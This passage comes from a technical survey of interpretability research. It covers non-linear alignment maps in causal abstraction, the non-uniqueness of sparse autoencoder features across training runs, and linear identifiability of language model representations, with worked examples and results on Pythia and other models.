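| First | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First | RevNet | 1.00 | Nearly the same |
| Second | Linear | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Second | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$" are both false, $q$ could be true or false. To match the second algorithm to the first network, the RevNet therefore had to use residual information about the input that the learned variables leave out. Unlike the RevNet, the linear map distinguished the algorithms.

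### Networks that cannot do the task

The researchers then applied the maps to networks with random weights. On the task with two pairs of items, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. Simpler maps scored well only on trained networks, and their scores rose gradually during training.

For language models, the researchers used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name, and outputs the other name. They intervened in the middle layer, swapping half of the coordinates. They scored only the model's preference between the two names, so guessing would score about 50%.

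Only the two larger models ever learn this task, but with an eight-layer RevNet, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes almost perfectly. It matched the 31M and 70M models less closely after full training than before, perhaps because the activations of small models come to point in nearly the same direction late in training, which makes their information harder to extract.

In the 410M model, the eight-layer map had near-perfect scores at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. RevNets of one or two layers reached that level later in training. The linear map's score followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. Of five other separately trained copies of the 410M model, one never learned the task. Another learned it but had poor scores even with a RevNet, which the researchers attributed to inadequate training of the map.

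The untrained models don't solve the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so these experiments extend the theorem to a case it doesn't cover. The proof suggests why this is possible. It needs that assumption only for runs without a swap, where the map and its inverse cancel and the output is the network's own answer. When the base and the source differ, the map can produce an activation that gives the right answer, even if the network couldn't have found that answer itself. Swapping coordinates between a prompt and itself would return the untrained model's own answer, which is no better than a guess. An IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a sign that the map has learned the task.

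### Which new inputs would expose the map

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A lookup table like the one in the toy example has no entries for new inputs. The scores above, however, come from held-out data, so the trained maps learned something more general than a table of sentences.

In the main experiments on language models, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. The researchers repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with one set of names for training and another for testing. For the untrained model, even the complex map, a RevNet, failed. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well.

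This control deserves more weight than its place in the appendix suggests. An untrained model gives each name an arbitrary vector and has no learned signal for "this name has occurred before", so the map probably had to learn to recognise each name separately. The trained model presumably already computes such a signal, in much the same form for every name, and a map that uses it will also work for new names. Testing the map on new names therefore distinguishes a rule that the model applies to every name from cases that the map has memorised.

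Tests on new values can't detect a map that has learned the rule itself. In the task with two pairs of items, practically every test item was a new random vector, and the RevNet still reached 80% on an untrained network. A flexible map can learn from examples a general way to tell whether two vectors are equal. Testing on new values is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the same map should also do badly on an untrained network under the same test.

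A harder test would use the supposed variable in a different task. A map trained on the indirect object task only has to find activations that favour one name over another. If the model has a variable for which name was repeated, the same swap should also change its answer to a question about who acted last, without retraining the map. Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved Llama's answer to a months question into an addition prompt and got the predicted sum. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might use separate variables for the two tasks.

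### The earlier dispute about probes

Researchers who trained probes had much the same argument a few years earlier. A powerful probe can predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations even if the model never computed it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training each probe a second time on a control task, in which every word type has a random label. They suggested reporting the gap between the two accuracies, because a probe that does well on both tasks is good at memorising.

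Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that this misunderstands what a probe measures. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, they contain all its information about grammar, and a weak probe only underestimates that information. The theorem on alignment maps extends this argument to interventions and also assumes that no information is lost. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues suggested reporting accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Voita and Titov, also in 2020, measured how many bits are needed to transmit the labels using the activations, which penalises a probe that is complicated or learns slowly.

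According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Some of the remedies proposed in that dispute still apply to alignment maps.

Control tasks carry over best. The control can be an untrained network or an algorithm that the network is known not to use. In the experiment with $p$, $q$ and $r$, the right algorithm scored 0.25 to 0.35 higher than the wrong one with the linear map, but practically the same with the RevNet. On this measure, the linear map's score is good evidence about which algorithm the network uses, while the RevNet's perfect score is no evidence at all.

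Reporting scores at several levels of complexity is also useful. In Pythia-410M, a near-perfect score required eight RevNet layers at the start of training but only one or two later, a change that a single score would not have shown. However, there is no natural cut-off in complexity for deciding whether a model implements the algorithm, and the number of layers is only one possible measure of complexity.

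Voita and Titov's measure should detect maps that have to learn the task from scratch. For the untrained 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. By then the map had been trained on about 1.5 million interventions. A map that only had to locate an existing variable would probably need far fewer.

Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, an alignment map also determines which activation the network receives after the swap. None of these remedies deals with this difference. A random-label control limits what the map can memorise about its inputs, but it doesn't directly restrict which activations the map can produce.

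### Restricting the map

Requiring the patched activation to stay close to those that ordinary inputs produce would not block the construction in the proof. In the toy network, the map sends the mixed code (1, 3) to (1, 1.01), which is 0.01 away from the ordinary activation (1, 1), and a closer point would also have worked. The spurious match comes from how the map assigns codes to activations, so a useful restriction has to limit the map itself.

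Requiring each variable to have its own block of coordinates doesn't help much either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable, whereas constructive abstraction does. After the change of coordinates, the theorem's map already gives each variable its own coordinate, but each of these coordinates identifies the entire input. Separate blocks are a real constraint only if something else limits the choice of coordinates.

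Researchers usually require the map between the network and the algorithm to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends this when there is independent reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise leaves researchers to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case. The evidence for linear encoding is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences develop clearly non-linear representations, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circular arrangement of weekdays, which critics of linearity often cite, is a weak counterexample here because a circle lies in a plane, and an intervention that uses a linear map can swap the whole plane.

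A linear map may still miss a real variable. When the researchers trained a network on the function of $p$, $q$ and $r$ without prescribing an algorithm, the linear score for the first algorithm rose in the last two layers and later fell, while the RevNet's score stayed near perfect. They hypothesize that the network first encoded the variables simply and then moved to a non-linear code. The RevNet's high score can't confirm this, because the RevNet also easily matched the wrong algorithm.

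*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using a tighter class of maps. The maps to and from the simpler description must be linear and must not lengthen any vector. This would exclude maps like the one in the "man" and "woman" example, which turned a small difference between inputs into a large change in the activation. It would not exclude every false match, because parasite features can also arise under rotations, which preserve length.

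Linguistic theory can also supply algorithms that a competent model should not implement. The parasite feature that tied a verb's number to its subject's gender can serve as such a control, and slightly extended rotations fail this test in several models. Sutter and colleagues found similar false matches outside grammar. One used the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to control its sentiment, and another used the presence of a carry to change a sum by amounts other than 10.

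Such controls can show that a class of maps is too permissive, but passing a few of them doesn't show that the class is restrictive enough. They are also easiest to design where the theory is settled. Nobody has an equally firm theory of how a language model ought to add, which is why the carry algorithm looked plausible. Sutter and colleagues also note that an alignment can be identifiable and still be parasitic, so even a unique answer wouldn't show that the network implements the algorithm.

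## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It needs only the activations, whereas distributed alignment search and its non-linear relatives need an algorithm to test. Researchers describe each direction by looking at the texts on which it is active, for example as "percent signs". They call the direction, together with its level of activity on each input, a feature.

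For an activation $x$, the SAE computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b$$

The columns of $D$ are the $m$ directions of the dictionary, each of length 1, and $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ to solve

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z \rVert_0 \le k$$

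where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. The popular TopK version simply keeps the $k$ largest entries. An older version sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the rest, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. In one experiment on the language model Pythia-160M, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used activations of 768 numbers, 4,096 directions and $k = 40$.

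Some researchers hope to get more than a compact description from SAEs. They want to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", an ambition quoted in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which might let someone verify that a model will never lie. This ambition assumes that the model has one set of features and that the SAE finds it. But the training objective only rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries. Hidden variables can't be identified without further assumptions, so any argument that the features are unique has to rely on sparsity.

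### Whether an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose the dictionary is known and consists of three directions in a plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. If a code may have only one non-zero entry, every activation lies on one of three lines. The lines meet only at zero, so each activation has exactly one code. If a code may have two non-zero entries, the activation $(1, 1)$ can be written as either $\sqrt{2}\,d_3$ or $d_1 + d_2$.

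Preferring the shorter code settles that case but not the activation (2, 1), which equals both $2d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3$, because each code uses two directions. A penalty on the sum of the entries would favor the second code, whose sum is 2.41 rather than 3. But the researcher chose that penalty, so the result is not evidence of how the network produced the activation.

The general condition for unique codes uses the spark of the dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries are unique whenever the spark exceeds $2k$. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, either the codes are equal or some group of at most $2k$ directions is dependent, which a spark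 above $2k$ rules out.

In the example, any two directions are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees unique codes for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. In 768 dimensions, the spark can be as high as 769, which would guarantee unique codes for $k$ up to 384. Random dictionaries almost always reach this limit, but a learned dictionary may not. If just three of its directions lie in one plane, the guarantee fails for every $k$ above 1.

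### Whether the data fix the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed when sparse data also determine the dictionary. Suppose the activations are $y_i = A a_i$, where $A$ has $m$ directions, each code $a_i$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries, and codes this sparse are unique. Suppose a learned dictionary $B$ of the same size reproduces every $y_i$ exactly, with codes $b_i$ that are just as sparse. If there are enough data of the right kind, then

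$$A = BP\Lambda, \qquad b_i = P\Lambda a_i$$

where $P$ reorders the features and $\Lambda$ rescales them. So each feature keeps its meaning.

For $k = 1$, the proof needs only one activation on each direction. Each activation must be a multiple of some column of $B$. Two of these activations can't be multiples of the same column, because they would then be multiples of each other, and the original directions are not. The columns of $B$ are therefore the original directions, reordered and rescaled.

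For larger $k$, the theorem requires data from each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ directions. Hillar and Sommer prove that $k + 1$ random codes from each set are enough with probability 1. They also show that $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ well-chosen codes work for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. With 10 directions and $k = 2$, the totals are 135 random codes or 4,050 well-chosen ones. With 4,096 directions and $k = 40$, even the smaller total is about $10^{98}$, far more than the 512 million tokens Nelson and colleagues trained on.

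These amounts are sufficient, but smaller samples may also work, and Hillar and Sommer think the amounts can be reduced. Other gaps between the theorem and practice are harder to close. Real text never produces most combinations of features, SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and nobody knows the true $m$ and $k$. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a dictionary that fits.

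### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the comparison used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs to make their average cosine similarity as high as possible. One matching used the encoder weights and another used the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared.

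Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature will not necessarily appear again in another training run. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which texts would activate it (a score of 0.87 out of 1). Its assigned partner in the other SAE activated on fragments of longer words, and their alignment was only 0.10.

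The overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or more active entries, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. If that is right, some of the disagreement reflects incomplete optimisation, and the activations may determine more than a single run recovers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports this in part. It required a cosine of 0.9 for a match and found that agreement between SAEs with 16,384 features rose during training, reaching 20% after about 200 million activations. When the SAEs were trained repeatedly on only 12,288 different activations, about 1 feature in 27,000 matched.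 But longer training is unlikely to remove the disagreement entirely, since Paulo and Belrose used forty times as many tokens as the 2026 study's longer runs and still found large differences.

SAEs can also agree because they share a starting point. In the same 2026 study, two SAEs started with identical weights but were trained on the data in a different order, and their overlap fell to 30% during training. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, were trained with the same seed, so similarities between their dictionaries may partly come from that choice.

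The results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) make the disagreement between runs look less damaging. The researchers estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, across several models and types of SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. They also tended to lie in lower-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs, so the data seem to determine those subspaces but not the individual feature directions within them.

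### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The number of features is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any one size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some of these features could replace ones that behaved similarly, while others improved the reconstruction when added, which shows that the smaller SAE was missing information.

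They then trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first. Features from large dictionaries were often combinations of features like those in a smaller dictionary. Larger dictionaries were therefore more complete, but their features were not basic units. Similarly, $d_3$ in the plane is the rescaled sum of two other features, although it looks like a separate one.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features can still exist. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ "atoms" with non-negative weights, that different sparse codes give clearly different activations, and that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ atoms with enough variation. Under these conditions, any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation must use at least $2K$ entries for some activations.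 This extends Hillar and Sommer's result to rival dictionaries that may differ in size or sparsity.

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to be exact. With suitable sparsity and a reconstruction error close to the best possible, an SAE should recover the atoms that are most common in its data. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. The theorem guarantees recovery if

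$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the atoms are in order from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so making the dictionary 100 times larger multiplies it by about 10. (In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.)

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually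 near zero.

They also suggest why features seem to split as a dictionary grows. For example, the atoms might be "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, the SAE learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, the general feature returns. A feature for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern, responding to 96% of the examples beginning with "ab" at dictionary size 512, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. However, the dip disappeared when they allowed smaller SAEs more active entries, so an overly strict sparsity limit may be the cause.

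Even in this theory, a hierarchy leaves some ambiguity. If "cat" never occurs without "pet", then

$$a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}} = 2a_{\text{pet}} + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{pet}})$$

so the cat feature could have the direction $a_{\text{cat}}$ or $a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{pet}}$. Both are active on the same inputs, which is all the theorem for hierarchies promises. But adding one or the other to an activation would have different effects.

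The two studies of size disagree less than they seem to, because a larger dictionary can share a smaller fraction of its features with other dictionaries but a larger number of them. Paulo and Belrose's most frequently active features were also the ones common to all nine SAEs, as the theory predicts, although many unmatched features were active fairly often too. But Peng and colleagues tested consequences of their assumptions, not the assumptions themselves, and left the internal activations of language models for later work.

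### Features of a transformer that has learned nothing

Agreement between dictionaries would not show that their features come from the model's training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated interpretability scores did not separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples, and the score measures how well that description predicts which other texts activate the feature.

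This result may arise because a random transformer still assigns each token its own arbitrary vector. If the activations at some layer stay close to those vectors, a dictionary with one direction per token would reconstruct each activation from a single entry, and "the word *percent*" would perfectly describe when one of the features is active. Two SAEs might well both recover that feature, even though it would reflect a regularity in the text and nothing that the network had learned.

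The finding shows only that this kind of score doesn't distinguish a trained model from a random one. Their features may still differ. Claims about learned features need a randomised network as a baseline, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for probes. The same baseline would help test the atomic theory, for which principal components are a weak comparison because they have to be perpendicular and need not be sparse.

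### Recovery by training

The uniqueness theorems leave open whether training can find the right dictionary. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that it can for one algorithm and one statistical model of the data. They assume that the matrix of activations is $X = HV$, where the rows of $V$ are the true features and each row of $H$ has only a few nonzero entries, all positive. Their algorithm adjusts a threshold for each feature during training so that the feature is active on some inputs but not many. If the data come from this model and meet some further conditions, the algorithm recovers every true feature.

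On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a practical version of the algorithm learned more consistent features than the standard methods in the comparison. This supports the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that Qwen's activations follow the statistical model. Nobody has a list of Qwen's true features to check the learned ones against.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, are more pessimistic. Their SAE is simpler, with no thresholds and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assume that each true feature is independently absent with probability $S$, and that features sharing dimensions point partly against one another. As $S$ approaches 1, an activation almost never contains two features at once, and the best SAE recovers the features exactly, but it generally fails to do so when the data is less sparse.

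In one of their examples, the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the last two features have opposite directions, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). No method could recover the true strengths from this activation, because raising the strengths of both opposing features by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged.

In another example, three directions are 120 degrees apart and the strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which doesn't reproduce the activation. The sparse code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reproduce it exactly, so the simple encoder adds an error of its own. The main assumption is about $S$, which researchers can't measure in a language model without first identifying the unknown features it describes.

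### Making the autoencoder identifiable

Nelson and colleagues call SAEs identifiable if two of them, trained separately on unlimited data, have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition doesn't refer to true features. They prove that a shared dictionary isn't enough, because two encoders can use the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different features. The proof uses directions that lie in one plane, as in the example with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$.

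Their positive result replaces the spark condition with one that leaves a margin for error. Take the features active on any two inputs and call the combined set $S$. For every code $z$ that uses only features in $S$, the dictionary must satisfy

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert D_S z \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Features that occur in the data must be nearly perpendicular to each other, and they must occur in varied combinations and strengths. Two SAEs that meet these conditions disagree by an amount that shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They fixed the proof by using a stronger assumption.

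They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative entries, added a penalty for features that are far from perpendicular, and replaced the encoder with one that refines the code over five rounds. The table gives the average cosine between matched directions and the overlap (Jaccard index) between the sets of features that two SAEs activate on the same input.

| Version | Overlap, synthetic data | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
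|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative entries | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the new encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On data generated from a random dictionary, the full method worked almost perfectly. On Pythia, it had the lowest error, but its runs agreed with each other slightly less than those of plain TopK did. Most of the improvement on Pythia came from allowing negative entries. The penalty made the codes less consistent, although it helped a separate algorithm that solved for codes using the learned dictionary. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimisation.

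They measured how close to perpendicular the features were in Pythia, a check that most of this theoretical work lacks. But they measured an average, while the theorem requires a bound for practically every pair of inputs. The guarantee also becomes tight only as the error approaches zero, and an error of 0.15 on activations of length 1 is not obviously small enough.

### Atoms that can be told apart

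Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use a related condition that is easier to calculate. Let $\mu$ be the largest similarity between any two directions. Codes with at most $K$ entries are unique if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

In the plane example, $\mu$ is 0.71, so the condition holds for $K = 1$ but fails for $K = 2$, where the limit is 0.33. For $K = 40$, the limit is 0.013. No set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can meet that limit with ordinary cosines, because at least one pair must have a similarity of 0.033 or more.

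Hu and colleagues instead measure similarity with an inner product derived from the activations, and don't require every pair to pass. Their "stability" score is the highest quantile of similarity and sparsity at which the condition still holds. They prove that SAEs with learned activation thresholds can find suitable atoms under certain assumptions. They also tested a version whose entries can be positive or negative. On Wikipedia text in Gemma 2 2B, it explained 97% of the variance and had a stability of 99.8%, compared with 89% and 39% for TopK. It also had the best average scores on the other models they tested, including Qwen3.5-9B and two image generators.

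So they checked the condition on real language models, at least in this relaxed form. The remaining few tenths of a percent matter for a strict uniqueness claim, since they can include the most similar directions and the least sparse inputs. "Stability" here refers to the uniqueness of codes given a dictionary. The score can't establish that a second training run would find the same atoms, because two perpendicular directions in a plane satisfy the condition perfectly, and so does the same pair after any rotation.

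### Using features that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Nelson's experiments give this view some support. The features of all four versions in the table recovered known concepts with between 90.6% and 90.9% accuracy, despite the large differences in consistency. The most consistent version had the lowest accuracy, though by a trivial margin.

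This defence works for tasks whose success can be measured directly, such as classifying texts, but not for trying to show that a model will never lie. If a third of the features in a typical run appear in none of eight other runs, failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

According to Nelson and colleagues, a 2025 position paper by Song and colleagues proposed that, for claims about what a model contains, researchers prioritize consistency across training runs and measure it by matching dictionaries. Nelson's results are a reason to report the overlap of active features too. Gerasimov and colleagues went further and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. They also pooled distinct features from several runs into a new SAE, which was more stable and explained as much of the variance.

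Measured consistency depends on the training budget, the matching threshold and whether the runs shared a starting point, so reports of it would have to include all three. Consistency could be high even when the features only identify tokens in an untrained network. SAEs trained on differences between paired prompts, which Joshi and colleagues favour, use more than sparsity to decide which directions count as separate concepts.

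## Two language models with the same predictions: what their representations must share

If two separately trained language models assign the same probability to every next token in every context, and one further condition holds, their last-layer activations must be linear transformations of each other. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. By contrast, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can share fewer than half of their features.

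### Log-ratios against a reference token

Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model computes for the context $x$ just before its final matrix, and let $g(y)$ be the row of that matrix for the token $y$. The logit of $y$ is the inner product of the two, so

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y')\big)}$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'(x)$ and $g'(y)$, gives the same probabilities, and that all these vectors have $M$ coordinates. The proof takes four steps:

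1. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and divide $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$.
2. The two models have the same ratios, so $f'(x)^{\top}\big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big) = f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$.
3. Write this equation for $M$ different tokens. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of $L$ and $L'$, the $M$ equations become $L'^{\top} f'(x) = L^{\top} f(x)$.
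4. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^{\top})^{-1} L^{\top}$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the token vectors, so the same $A$ works for every context. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the inverse transpose of $A$ relates the differences between token vectors in one model to those in the other.

The further condition, called diversity, is that the differences between token vectors must point in $M$ independent directions. This requires at least $M + 1$ tokens, and GPT-2 small has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because random starting weights satisfy it with probability one.

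If a linear probe applies weights $w$ to $f(x)$, applying the weights $(A^{\top})^{-1}w$ to $f'(x)$ gives exactly the same outputs. Any two groups of contexts that a flat boundary separates in one model can therefore be separated by a flat boundary in the other. Parallel differences between representations also stay parallel. However, lengths and angles can change, and so can the meaning of a single coordinate, as it does in the rotated copy.

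### A stretched copy

Suppose a model has three tokens and represents each context and each token as a vector with two coordinates. If we make a copy by multiplying the second coordinate of every context vector by three and dividing the second coordinate of every token vector by three, the copy makes the same predictions.

| | Original | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Context P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
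| Context Q | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Cosine between P and Q | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Token vectors | (0, 0), (1, −3), (0, 3) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) |
| Logits on P | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Logits on Q | 0, −2, 3 | 0, −2, 3 |

With the first token as the reference, the formula from step 4 recovers the stretch from the token vectors:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

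A probe that separates P from Q by testing whether the second coordinate exceeds 0.5 also works in the copy if the threshold is changed to 1.5. But the cosine similarity between the two contexts is fairly high in the original and fairly low in the copy. Principal components, nearest neighbours and probes trained with a penalty on large weights also depend on lengths and angles, so they may give different results in the two models.

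In the same example, reading a property and changing it can require different directions. Suppose a researcher uses the direction (1, 1) in the original both as the weights of a probe and as a vector to add to the activations. To have the same effects in the copy, the probe needs the weights (1, 0.33) and the added vector has to be (1, 3). The cosine between these is only 0.6, so a concept that has a single direction in the original can have two different ones in the copy.

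### Dimensions that the predictions do not use

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample without diversity, in which the three token vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three tokens are enough for two coordinates, but the differences between these vectors all lie along the second axis. Each vector starts with 1, so the first coordinate of a context vector adds the same amount to every logit. The contexts (5, 2) and (−1, 2), for example, have the logits 5, 7, 3 and −1, 1, −3, which give identical probabilities. A second model can therefore distort the first coordinate in any way and still make the same predictions, so there may be no linear map between the two models' representations.

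The general theorem separates the part of each vector that affects the predictions from the part that does not. Two models have equal predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect the predictions and a matching map relates the token vectors. Those parts must therefore have the same number of dimensions, although the models can have different widths. The part that does not affect the predictions may contain anything, much like the causally disconnected directions that Makelov and colleagues found in MLPs, so a probe that finds information there in one model may find nothing in the other.

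Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear properties every model with the same predictions must share. One such property concerns a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the vector for $s$ followed by $q$ is a linear function of the vector for $s$ alone, plus a constant, at least in the dimensions that determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no". A linear probe on the vector for $s$ can then predict the model's answer. If this property involves only dimensions that affect the predictions, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do.

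Parallel differences have a similar status. The difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the dimensions that matter, exactly when

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid x)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid x)} = \beta \, \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid x)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid x)} \quad \text{for every context } x$$

with one non-zero constant $\beta$. One could test this without looking inside the model at all. Outside those dimensions, the theorem allows the differences to point anywhere.

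This does not explain why researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the principal components of whole vectors, since large distortions in the unused dimensions would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that trained models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours models with little in the unused dimensions. Their theorem explains why a linear property would be common to many models, but not why it arises.

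### Predictions that are close but not equal

Two models with enough capacity would make equal predictions if both were trained to the optimum on the same data, but real training stops short of the optimum. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' predictions can be nearly equal, by the usual measure of closeness, without their vectors being nearly linearly related.

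The usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities, so it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the other swaps the last two, the divergence is only about 0.002. But the log-ratio of the second token's probability to the third's changes from 2.2 to −2.2, and the proof of linear identifiability relies on such ratios.

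Nielsen and colleagues built their counterexample from token vectors of equal length that point in different directions, with each context vector closest to one of them. To make a second model, they shuffled the token vectors among the tokens and moved each group of context vectors along with its token. Both models have the same most likely token in every context, but the second most likely token differs. As the token vectors get longer, both models assign more probability to the most likely token and their predictions converge, while the context vectors stay where they are.

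| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Average correlation after the best linear alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
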